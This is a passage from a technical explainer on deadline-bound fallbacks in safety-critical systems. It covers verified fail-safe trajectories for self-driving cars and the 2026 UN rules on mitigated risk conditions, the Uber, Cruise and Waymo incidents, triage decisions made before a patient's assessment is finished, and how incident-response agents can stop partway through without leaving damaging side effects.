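| The sensors report every obstacle as soon as it comes into view | A missed or misjudged detection |

The limits matter most for pedestrians. In their tests, Pek and colleagues capped a pedestrian's acceleration at 0.6 metres per second squared. Under that limit, someone standing at the kerb could move only 30 centimetres in the first second, but many people set off faster.

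When a road user breaks one of the rules, the software stops assuming that this road user will obey it and predicts a wider range of movements. But this helps only the next plan. The stored trajectory was checked under the old assumption, so if the planner is late when someone swerves into the wrong lane, the car will be following a trajectory whose guarantee no longer holds. The car therefore has to keep checking the stored trajectory against new sensor data, as with the shifted plan in predictive control.

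The safety check can also be late. It takes longest in crowded scenes, where there are more road users to predict and the planner is also slow. *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (Gruber and Althoff) describes a check that starts with a coarse model, which gives a quick and cautious result, and refines the model if there is time. The coarse model overestimates where others could go, so an early result may reject a safe plan but will not accept one that the finer model would find unsafe. Few other anytime algorithms err only on the safe side when stopped early.

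### The published tests

Althoff and Dolan demonstrated an earlier form of the check in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University (*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, 2014). Pek and colleagues then ran the full framework on a highway scenario from a public benchmark and an urban one that BMW had recorded. In the highway scenario, the fail-safe trajectory swerved onto the shoulder. They used a computer with a 1.4-gigahertz processor and 8 gigabytes of memory, so the method does not need special hardware.

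Pek and Althoff then tested the method on a BMW 7-series. In some tests they replaced the intended plan with random steering and acceleration, and the safety layer had to keep the car safe. They also measured how often the method would intervene in recorded city traffic, and concluded that it could greatly reduce accidents without making the car overly cautious.

These tests are encouraging but small. Pek and colleagues estimate that there are 10⁸² or more distinct traffic situations, which is why they check each plan on the road instead of relying on tests beforehand. Random steering also tests how the car handles a bad plan, but not a late one. When a plan is late, the guarantee depends on the stored trajectory still being readable and the controller still being able to follow it. Pek and colleagues therefore keep the trajectory in redundant memory, so that the car can carry it out even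 if the computer running the safety layer fails.

### The mitigated risk condition

A fail-safe trajectory usually ends with the car standing still, which counts as safe under the method if the car is in a suitable place. Regulators have had to decide which places are suitable. The older term for the stopped state was "minimal risk condition", which BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. The UN rules of 2026 use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is more modest and probably more accurate.

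The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted these rules on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving reported in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One text, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other, Global Technical Regulation 26, falls under a separate agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

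Neither regulation was in general force by early December 2026. According to a United Nations notice (2026), Regulation 185 counts as adopted under its treaty unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The Global Technical Regulation depends on national lawmaking. The US road safety agency NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start incorporating some or all of it, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides it can't.

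The rules set out when a car must go into a mitigated risk condition, but not how it should get there or where it should end up. The *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks the negotiations, summarises the draft guidance. The car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and may have its hazard lights flashing. The examples of end states are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. A car can therefore reach a mitigated risk condition by stopping in the fast lane of a motorway at night or by parking in a side street, which is far less risky.

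Other requirements limit what the car may do. In April 2026 SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed guidance clarifying that a car which leaves the conditions it was designed for must aim to stop in a safe location and comply with traffic rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal covers both features that can hand over to a person in the car and features that cannot. The requirements also forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic.

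The logic for a late plan also applies to features that rely on a person to take over, because the handover has a deadline too. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that the car should go into a mitigated risk condition if there is too little time for a handover, or if the person has not properly taken over when the time runs out. Their stated aim was to avoid leaving an unprepared person in control.

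A British paper from the same month, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists collisions, faults, remote termination, leaving the permitted conditions and failed handovers as reasons for a mitigated risk condition. It does not list slow computation separately. A single late plan should not count as a fault, since the stored trajectory is meant to cover it, but the manufacturer has to decide how many late plans in a row do. The limit of m misses in k cycles from the requirements section is a natural way to specify this.

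### Stops that nobody has to report

The UN rules require manufacturers to report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needed. In another comment of April 2026, SAE argued that this requirement does not cover a car that reaches one in an unsafe place. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE's reasons were that the regulation does not define an unsafe stop location or require reports of conflicts with other road users during the manoeuvre.

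The later drafting favoured SAE's position. In July, the working group removed the passages about the choice of stop location from the guidance and postponed the question of stops that may have contributed to a collision until the next phase. But it added another kind of failure, in which the car does not reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. A stop on a level crossing could therefore count as a failure if the safety case rules out such places, but not if it doesn't mention them. The guidance goes to a vote in March 2027.

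There is a similar gap for remote help. The list of things to report includes cases where a car needed remote interaction to get through a situation, but the working group agreed as a compromise to give no guidance on that item (GlobalAutoRegs). Consumer Reports (2026) asked the US government to require crash and incident reports to state whether the car had started to enter a minimal risk condition and whether anyone had assisted it remotely. Without such data, outsiders will find it hard to tell how often robotaxis stop in bad places.

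### Tempe, 2018: one second without braking

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never recognised that she was crossing the road.

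The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay at that point, which they called action suppression, because false alarms had been making the car brake hard. During that second, the system was supposed to verify the hazard and the human operator could take over, but the operator was not watching the road. When the second was over, 0.2 seconds remained, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

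The car lost more than four seconds to misperception and one second to a delay that its designers had chosen. No computation was late, but the delay had the same effect as a slow planner, because the car was not following a plan that accounted for the hazard. The car was travelling at about 43 mph 1.2 seconds before impact and was roughly 22 metres from the hazard. It would have needed 26 metres to stop when braking at 7 metres per second squared, so a collision was probably unavoidable by then, but immediate braking would have cut the impact speed to around 20 mph.

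The false alarms were a problem, but the engineers were wrong to make the car wait for the check before doing anything. It could have braked gently while checking. At 3 metres per second squared, a one-second false alarm would slow the car by only 3 metres per second. If the alarm were real, the car would already be moving more slowly and have more time to respond.

Fail-safe planning alone would not have solved the perception problem, because its predictions use the obstacle type and state that perception supplies. When an object's type was uncertain, the planner would have to allow for any movement that a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian could make.

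### San Francisco, 2023: a pullover with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, ran her over and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled out of traffic because, according to the investigation that Cruise commissioned, its software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car.

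Misperception caused the second movement, not time pressure, since the car had already stopped. The harm came from the fallback. Pulling over is usually better than blocking a lane, but it too relies on knowing what is around the car. Under the threshold from the requirements section, if clearing the lane is worth 1 point, staying put 0 and dragging someone −1,000, the car should move only if it is more than 99.9% certain that nobody is in the way or underneath.

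A comment by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, quotes the draft UN rules as requiring a car to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent". This would have kept the Cruise car still, because it had detected the collision and misidentified only the type. The Alliance objects that the rule seems to assume police or other responders will arrive quickly, which doesn't happen everywhere. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs allows for cases where someone needs to move a driverless car before anyone can verify that its system still works, and says a responder may be permitted to drive the car manually.

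The rule can endanger passengers, because a damaged car that stays put on a motorway is at risk of a second collision. Even so, moving blindly seems worse in most places, and a remote operator who can see the car's surroundings could shorten the wait.

### San Francisco, 2025: waiting for a remote answer

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put traffic lights out across much of San Francisco, and some Waymo robotaxis stopped in the road with their hazard lights on. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the street for replies.

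These cars had mostly perceived the situation correctly, and the delay came from the remote help rather than their own computers. Anything that makes one car in a city request help is likely to affect hundreds at the same moment, so remote help tends to be slowest when the fleet needs it most. Suppose 20 remote workers take half a minute for each request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If a power cut raises the number of requests from 10 to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting and the next one to join the queue will wait five minutes, a delay that could not be predicted from average response times on ordinary days.

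A request for remote help therefore needs its own time limit and fallback. At a traffic light that has lost power, the car could wait 15 seconds for a reply. If none comes, it could either cross under the four-way-stop rule, if its own check allows that, or pull over where it isn't in the way. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

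It also matters how much the remote worker does. A British paper of October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person supplies information while the car continues to drive itself, from remote driving, in which the person controls the car. Remote driving is a poor fallback for anything urgent, since a lost connection would leave the car without a driver. With remote assistance, the car can always fall back on its own stored trajectory. The paper suggests that new requirements may be needed for what a car does when the remote support it expects does not come, which is the situation the Waymo cars were in.

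### Blocked roads and emergency crews

A stopped car can also harm people far from it, for example by blocking an ambulance. The UN rules require a car to react appropriately to priority vehicles and to have a strategy for detecting and following instructions from police and other road safety agents. The draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs describes includes "pull over", "give way" and "move out of the way" among these instructions, which may come from lights, sirens, signs or recorded messages. A manufacturer may meet the requirement through remote intervention or by letting the responder drive the car. Neither option helps a fire crew much if the remote worker takes five minutes to reply or a firefighter has to stop work to move a robotaxi.

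The ban on unreasonable disruption is less specific. GlobalAutoRegs records a British revision to the guidance in April 2026, clarifying that ordinary waiting, such as at an unprotected turn, is not a violation. The designer still has to decide how many seconds a stop can last before it becomes unreasonable.

A California law, AB 1777, whose main provisions took effect in July 2026, lets emergency officials send a robotaxi company a message that marks out an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. In the example with 200 waiting cars, a company that had to guide each one out by hand would miss the deadline, so the cars have to be able to act on the order themselves. The federal regulator, NHTSA, opened a consultation on voluntary guidance on 31 July 2026. The proposed topics include remote assistance and interactions with emergency responders,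 but the comment period runs until July 2027.

### Which answer suits which situation

| Situation | What the car should do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One or a few late plans on an open road | Follow the stored trajectory | It is still verified, and braking now would surprise the traffic behind |
| No new plan by the time-to-react | Carry out the stored stop or swerve | This is the last moment at which it is sure to work |
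| Planner keeps failing on a fast road | Continue to the shoulder or an exit with a simpler verified planner, and stop in the lane only if that fails | A stopped car in a fast lane is itself a hazard |
| Possible obstacle that perception has not confirmed | Brake gently while checking | Waiting uses up the time in which braking works |
| After a collision | Stay still until someone has checked around and under the car | The car may not know what it has hit |
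| Dark signal or unclear junction, remote help slow | Wait for a fixed time, then use the car's own rule or pull over | The whole fleet may be waiting for the same few people |
| In the way of an emergency vehicle, or on a level crossing | Move clear at low speed along a path the car has checked | Standing still is not a safe state there |

The car can avoid much of what the last row describes by planning ahead. Every stored trajectory has a known end point, so verification can reject any that ends on railway tracks, in a junction or across the exit of a fire station. In the earlier example, the car had to stop at a junction 48 metres away unless it found a better trajectory. If the junction is 15 metres across and the car is 5 metres long, a trajectory through it must end at least 68 metres from the starting point. The car must verify such a trajectory by the time it reaches its braking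 point at 3 seconds. If the planner is late, the car stops before the junction, where it may hold up the drivers behind it but does not block the junction.

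## Clinical triage: what to report when the assessment is unfinished

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. A car whose plan is late can usually stop, but triage has no such safe state, because waiting may be the most dangerous option for a seriously ill patient. Under-triage gives a sick patient too low a priority, so they wait while their condition worsens. Over-triage gives a high priority to someone who could have waited, which takes staff and beds away from others. It can also worsen crowding, as *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* points out, and crowded departments have worse outcomes.

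The deadline is harder to determine in triage than in driving. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) explains that the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester triage scales use the category to decide how long a patient can wait. A system that computes the category therefore can't know its deadline until it has finished. Designers have to set the cut-off for the sickest patient the system might be assessing.

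### Protocols that check for danger first

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which 94% of US emergency departments use, sorts patients into five levels, with 1 the most urgent. A nurse works through four decision points in a fixed order:

1. Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention? If so, the level is 1.
2. Is the patient at high risk of deteriorating, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
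3. How many kinds of resource, such as laboratory tests or scans, will the patient need? The level is 3 for several, 4 for one and 5 for none.
4. Are any vital signs outside the limits for the patient's age? If so, the nurse reconsiders the level and may raise it.

This is close to an anytime algorithm that checks for the most dangerous possibilities first. The Emergency Nurses Association tells nurses not to delay care to take a full set of vital signs when a patient is visibly deteriorating. However, only urgent patients can be given a final level early. A "yes" at the first decision point is enough to assign a level, but after a "no" every other level is still possible. If the assessment stops after the third point, the patient has a plausible level of 3, 4 or 5, but nobody has checked the vital signs for a hidden problem.

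Even a finished assessment is often wrong. According to the handbook, nurses using the ESI assign the correct level in about 59% of cases, and research has found that they are about 43% accurate at the second decision point.

NEWS2, an early warning score that most British hospitals use, adds points for abnormal breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature, blood pressure, pulse and consciousness, and for the use of extra oxygen. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) calls for an urgent response at 5 points and an urgent or emergency response at 7. A patient who scores 3 on a single measurement also needs an urgent review.

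Suppose a patient is breathing 22 times a minute and has a pulse of 112, which score 2 points each. Nobody has measured the blood pressure because the cuff is missing, and everything else is normal. The score is 4, in the low-risk band. On the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS observation chart* (2022), a systolic pressure of 105 would add 1 point and reach the urgent threshold, and a pressure of 85 would add 3 and reach the emergency one. No measurement can subtract points, so an incomplete score is a lower bound and can only err towards under-triage. Gruber and Althoff's coarse safety check for cars errs in the opposite, safer direction.

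### What a missing measurement means

The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020) addresses this weakness by basing the response on why the measurement is missing. Staff without the equipment should calculate the score anyway and mark it as incomplete, and they may respond at a lower threshold. Staff who have the equipment but can't get a reading should respond immediately, since the patient may be too ill for the device to work. If it is unclear whether a patient's confusion is new, staff should assume it is, which adds 3 points to the score.

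*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti et al., 2026) used records from a Greek university hospital, where vital signs were missing mainly for patients who were clearly not very ill. A model trained on such records could learn to take a missing value to mean that a patient is less ill. When a deadline cuts off an assessment, however, a value may be missing only because the system ran out of time, so software should store the reason for each missing value along with the data.

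### Stopped before the blood results

Suppose a 67-year-old man has had abdominal pain since the morning. He is alert, with a pulse of 96, a breathing rate of 18, an oxygen saturation of 97% and a normal blood pressure and temperature. His vital signs are within the ESI's limits for adults, and he needs blood tests and a scan, so his provisional level is 3. An AI system is waiting for the blood results, which could show that part of his bowel is losing its blood supply. The cut-off comes before the results arrive. At that point, the system estimates a 10% probability that he belongs in level 2.

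Let under-triage cost 30 points and over-triage cost 2. If the system hands over to a nurse with a list of what is unfinished, the nurse's check costs half a point. Assume that the nurse recognises 80% of the patients who are really urgent and wrongly escalates 10% of the others. The average costs are then:

| What the system returns | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| The provisional category, level 3 | 0.1 × 30 | 3.0 |
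| The most urgent category still plausible, level 2 | 0.9 × 2 | 1.8 |
| A handover with the unfinished parts listed | 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 30 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 | 1.3 |
| No output | 0.1 × 30, if he simply keeps waiting | At least 3.0 |

Level 3 is probably correct, but a wrong level 3 would do much more harm than a wrong level 2. Under the expected-value rule from the requirements section, the system should report level 2 rather than level 3 whenever the probability that the patient is urgent exceeds 2/32, or about 6%. Returning nothing is worse than returning level 3, because staff may take the silence to mean that the system found no problem.

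The handover is the best option only if the nurse's check catches at least 63% of urgent patients; otherwise level 2 is better. The 43% accuracy at the ESI's second decision point suggests that the check may fall short of this. The man's vital signs may also be falsely reassuring. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that age and regular medication can suppress the body's usual responses in older patients, so a good handover would mention his medication as well as the missing blood results.

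### Why always escalating fails in a crowded department

A system that always chose the most urgent category would never under-triage anyone. It would also have scored 50% in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, because half of the 50 written cases needed immediate emergency care. The six language models tested averaged 89% accuracy.

The harm from over-triage depends on how many patients are escalated. Suppose 20 patients arrive every hour and the department can promptly see 6 urgent ones. The system finishes assessing 10 and correctly marks 2 as urgent. It runs out of time on the other 10, one of whom is urgent. If it escalates all 10, the urgent queue receives 12 patients an hour and grows by 6. After two hours, a patient who joins the queue has 12 people ahead and a two-hour wait, even if that patient is one of the 3 an hour who are urgent.

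With handovers, the nurse's checks would add an average of 1.7 patients an hour to the urgent queue, bringing the total to 3.7, which the department can manage. The ten checks take three minutes each, or half of one nurse's time. Handovers are an improvement but not a complete solution, because the checks miss one urgent patient every five hours.

Cut-offs are likely to be most frequent when the department is busiest, because the laboratory and any shared servers are busy then too. Waymo's remote workers had the same problem during the San Francisco power cut. An overly sensitive trigger would also cause "alert fatigue" and could overwhelm the teams that respond, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017).

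As the queue grows, the threshold for escalating should rise. If the penalty for over-triage is 5 points instead of 2, the threshold goes from 6% to 14%, and the man with abdominal pain no longer reaches it. But the Emergency Nurses Association calls it dangerous to lower a patient's ESI level because of crowding. A system can accommodate both points by basing the category on the patient alone and letting crowding affect only the response, such as how soon a nurse checks on him. It can also return a narrower range than "everything still possible", for example by using prediction sets (see the section on perception models).

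### Recent studies of AI triage

ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, had the most alarming result. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested it in January 2026 on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. The service assigned too low a priority in 52% of its answers to clear emergencies.

The 52% figure comes from 64 answers about two conditions. The service under-triaged a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. It made no such errors in a separate set of 128 answers about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. The study therefore shows a weakness with emergencies that are still developing, and 52% is a poor estimate of the error rate for emergencies in general.

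The same study gives a rough idea of how a model behaves before results arrive, because each case had one version with vital signs, examination findings and test results, and one without. Leaving out this information mostly made the service more cautious. Over-triage rose from 34% to 95% for people who could safely stay at home, and from 12.5% to 31% for people who needed a doctor within a day or two.

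For diabetic ketoacidosis, adding test results made the answers worse. The service under-triaged 5 of 16 versions with test results and none without them. In several of the wrong answers, it described normal potassium and kidney readings as reassuring, although other results showed the emergency. Later information can therefore lead a model to replace a correct early answer with a wrong one, even when it has time to finish.

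The required answer format also matters. The ChatGPT Health test required a single letter from A to D, even where the service would normally have asked a question. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reran the 60 cases on six leading models in four formats. The models did slightly worse when the cases were rewritten in a patient's own words and they could answer in free text. They did best when they had to choose a category for the same rewritten cases. A forced answer at a cut-off is therefore not necessarily bad, but engineers should test the exact format they will use.

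A model's own confidence may be of little help in deciding what to escalate. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 written psychiatric cases and asked for a confidence rating with each answer. The chatbots reported high confidence in 96% of all ratings, including all 23 times they under-triaged an emergency. A rule that escalated only low-confidence answers would therefore have caught none of these errors.

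Results from studies with real patients are more mixed. Nedos and colleagues compared seven models with the ESI levels physicians assigned to 39,375 patients. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The best model, DeepSeek v3.1, reached 0.467, and the models tended to over-triage. DeepSeek also produced the most unusable outputs, 9.6% compared with 2.1% for GPT-5 in thinking mode. The researchers excluded unusable outputs from the scores, but a hospital would have to use its fallback for each one.

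*Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5-mini was right 73% of the time on the narrower task of deciding which of two children was more urgent. The pairs were drawn from 228,104 visits, and accuracy was higher when the difference in urgency was larger.

Two reviews of AI triage tools report lower under-triage rates than the ChatGPT Health test. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports under-triage rates of 2% to 17% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29%. The lowest under-triage rate may reflect a definition that counted only harmful errors. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* cites one study with an under-triage rate of 8.9%.

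There is less evidence on whether patients do better. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, randomly assigned 18,000 adults to AI-supported triage, the ESI or the Manchester system. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with AI than with the Manchester system, and complications fell from 10.3% to 4.4%. These effects are surprisingly large. The confidence interval is so narrow that, by a rough calculation, it would require about 500 deaths among the 12,000 patients in those two groups, which is a lot for an emergency department. Other hospitals should repeat the trial before anyone relies on it.

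None of these studies stopped a model partway through its computation and recorded the category it returned. They show how finished assessments go wrong, and under-triage could be more or less common after an interruption.

### Thinking budgets on medical questions

The closest evidence comes from medical exam questions. *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two families of language models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, on 15 sets of 200 multiple-choice questions. The models were tested with thinking budgets from zero to 1,024 tokens, and with no limit.

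Because DeepSeek-R1 lacks Qwen3's built-in budget setting, the researchers let it write a full reasoning trace, kept only the first 64 to 1,024 tokens and had it answer from those. This resembles an interruption because the model wrote the trace without any information that it would be cut short.

Reasoning improved accuracy by 15% to 20% for small models and 5% to 10% for large ones. Most of the gain came in the first 256 tokens, and there was little more after 512. Bi and colleagues summarise the pattern as

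accuracy = α ln(T + 1) + β ln(M) + γ

where T is the number of thinking tokens, M is the model's size in billions of parameters, and γ depends on how hard the questions are. The general shape is believable, but the numbers don't fit together. With their α of 0.08, the first 256 tokens alone would add 44 percentage points, more than twice the largest gain they report. Designers should measure their own performance profile instead of using this formula.

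Average scores can hide individual questions on which a little reasoning is worse than none. On a question about an 84-year-old man with a brain haemorrhage, three of the five DeepSeek models answered correctly with no reasoning, wrongly when cut off at 64 tokens, and correctly again at 1,024. The 14-billion-parameter version was right at 0 tokens, wrong at 64, right at 128, wrong at 256 and 512, and right at 1,024. These models lack conditional monotonicity, meaning that their answer to a given question can get worse as they reason for longer.

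Another question asked for a score that estimates the risk of stroke after a brief warning attack. The correct total was 4. Without reasoning, all five DeepSeek models answered 3, and the 14-billion-parameter version still did so at 512 tokens. In its full trace, the largest Qwen3 model added the points in order, and diabetes, the last item, raised the total from 3 to 4. Stopping the model just before that item would have left the same wrong total of 3, an incomplete sum that underestimated the patient's risk, as with NEWS2.

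Bi and colleagues suggest budgets of 64 to 128 tokens for routine screening, 256 to 512 for a standard diagnosis and at least 1,024 for complex cases. These budgets are difficult to apply to triage, where the system doesn't yet know whether the case is routine. They also counted tokens without measuring time, so an answer that stays within budget could still miss a deadline.

### Showing a partial answer to a hurried clinician

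In the United States, software that supports urgent clinical decisions generally counts as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets out four criteria that software for clinicians must meet to avoid this status. The fourth is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive tasks to fail this criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review.

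The FDA's examples of devices include alarms for sepsis or stroke, and software that monitors hourly oxygen and pulse readings for signs of deterioration. A triage system with a deadline of minutes would very probably be a device too, although the reasoning has changed somewhat since the previous version of the guidance. The third criterion requires software to support a clinician's judgement without replacing it. The National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of the wording under which time-critical software automatically failed this criterion. The guidance is not binding, and it leaves designers to decide what a device should display when its assessment is unfinished.

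The FDA bases its position partly on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. People may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. The FDA says this bias increases when a decision is urgent, because there is less time to consider other information. For the man with abdominal pain, a large "level 3" on the screen could lead staff to accept a wrong rating, and a blank screen could lead them not to act.

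People don't always follow cautious advice, though. In one study covered by *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, 60% of users who received an overly urgent recommendation intended to follow it. In another, 53% of patients whom the software classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. These were patients using the tools themselves, so the figures may not apply to clinicians.

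A small "provisional" label next to the category is therefore probably not enough. The FDA recommends that software it does not regulate as a device tell clinicians about missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs, and the same information would be useful here. The display could begin with the action and its time limit, then give the reason: "Check this patient by 14:20. Blood results not yet assessed. Vital signs at 14:05 suggest level 3." This wording is untested, and hospitals should try it with clinicians working under time pressure.

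The request to the nurse also needs a fallback. If nobody has confirmed the check by 14:20, the system could alert a second person, and move the man up the queue if that person doesn't respond either. When the blood results arrive, the system should assess them and update the category. The ESI allows a nurse to change a patient's level before a doctor or other provider has seen them, as long as the nurse records what changed, why the level changed and what action followed.

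## Incident response: what an agent leaves behind when stopped

A triage system that stops too early leaves a wrong or missing category, which does no harm until somebody relies on it. An agent that repairs an online service or shuts out an intruder restarts programs, edits firewall rules and replaces passwords as it works, so a cut-off leaves a partly changed system as well as an unfinished answer. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) calls an agent's execution reliable only if it never leaves unintended side effects, whatever the outcome. By that standard, answering "not finished" is safe only if the partly changed system is safe too.

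### Stopped after three of five steps

Suppose an intruder has stolen the password that an online shop's two servers use to reach the order database. The servers log in afresh for every order, while the intruder has a connection already open. An agent starts by disabling the stolen account:

| Step | The shop afterwards | The intruder afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disable the old account | No orders go through | Still connected |
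| 2. Create a new account | No orders go through | Still connected |
| 3. Give server A the new password | Half the orders go through | Still connected |
| 4. Give server B the new password | All orders go through | Still connected |
| 5. Close connections made with the old account | All orders go through | Locked out |

If the cut-off comes after step 3, half the orders fail and the intruder is still in the database. A different order avoids this:

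| Step | The shop afterwards | The intruder afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Let only the two servers connect to the database, and cut all other connections | All orders go through | Locked out, unless they control one of the servers |
| 2. Create a new account beside the old one | All orders go through | The same |
| 3. Give server A the new password | All orders go through | The same |
| 4. Give server B the new password | All orders go through | The same |
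| 5. Disable the old account | All orders go through | The stolen password is useless |

The agent can now stop after any step without interrupting the shop. It contains the danger first, and adds the new account before removing the old one. If it stops after step 3, the stolen password still works from both servers, so somebody has to finish the job before the intruder gets into either of them.

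### Steps that are safe to repeat

If an agent is cut off during a step, whoever takes over may not know whether the step took effect. *Agent libOS* (2026) separates three cases. Trying again is safe if the agent recorded no intention to act, or if it recorded one but can be shown to have sent nothing. If it may have sent the request, the outcome is unknown until someone checks.

Trying again is also safe if the step is idempotent, meaning doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Allow only these two addresses" is idempotent, but "Generate a new password" isn't, because a second run after step 3 would lock out server A. One remedy is to attach an identifier to each request. If a service receives the same identifier twice, it returns the first result without acting again.

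In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran office and cloud tasks in pairs, one run normal and one with a fault that hid the confirmation of a completed change. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs, but in those pairs they recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time. Retrying alone duplicated a change in 53% of trials. Attaching identifiers to calls reduced this only to 45%, because just three of the twelve tasks used a service that recognised them. Those three tasks had no duplicates. The main tests used small Llama models, though commercial models showed the same gap. When the fault struck partway through a change with several parts, the case closest to a cut-off after three of five steps, identifiers on single calls did not enable the agents to recover.

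Faults that researchers inject may be unusually awkward, so Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied failures that arose naturally in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. In each case, an agent's code failed after some of its changes had taken effect. They estimate that 24.6% of the recoveries did harm (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Two thirds of the 30 harmful recoveries in their sample repeated an earlier change, and the others deleted data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. The damage remained at the end of the run in all 30.

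Letting the model choose the identifiers did not help in a small pilot, because it often gave the same operation a new identifier. Identifying requests by their content would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases, but it would also have matched legitimate repeats. For a planned change, ordinary software can avoid both problems by numbering the steps before the first one runs.

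### Transactions, undo steps and checkpoints

A transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Databases offer transactions, but no single transaction covers a database, a firewall and two servers. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial solution, software that makes file changes in a shadow copy and queues messages and other outside actions until it has checked the whole task. If the agent stops before then, the software discards everything, with a median rollback time of about 4 milliseconds. This suits changes that can wait, but an agent that has to see whether a new setting revives a service must apply the setting first.

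For such changes, engineers can give every step an undo step and run the undo steps in reverse order. They need to test the undo steps as carefully as the original ones because an undo step can also end with its outcome unknown, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out.

A change can also undo itself. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) raises the possibility of tentative changes that expire unless somebody confirms them. Some network routers already work this way, so an engineer who accidentally cuts off their own access regains it a few minutes later. The agent needs no time at the cut-off to undo these changes, but the designer has to decide whether expiry is safe. Expiry would be wrong for step 1 of the safer order, since an expiring firewall rule would let the intruder back in.

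Checkpoints save the agent's own progress. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) reports experiments in which agents whose process had lost its memory recovered only if they had stored their progress elsewhere. But restoring an old checkpoint can be dangerous. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes agents that act on an outside system after a checkpoint, lose the record of that action when the checkpoint is restored, and repeat the action. The record of outside actions therefore has to be kept separate from the checkpoint.

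Some actions can't be undone. *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists payments, messages and deleted files among the effects that often can't be reversed, and found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. In incident response, an agent can't take back a password it has posted in a chat channel, or recover the contents of a machine's memory after switching the machine off. Backups can fail too, because ransomware groups now deliberately destroy them, as Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026*. Irreversible steps should therefore come last, and an agent should not start one shortly before the cut-off.

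Whoever takes over needs a log of what the agent has done. For the safer order, the log could read: "Steps 1 to 3 are done and checked. Steps 4 and 5 have not been started. The stolen password still works from both servers. Server B needs the new password by 14:30." Ordinary software should record each step before and after it runs, since an agent that has been cut off can't write a summary.

### STRATUS and its no-regression rule

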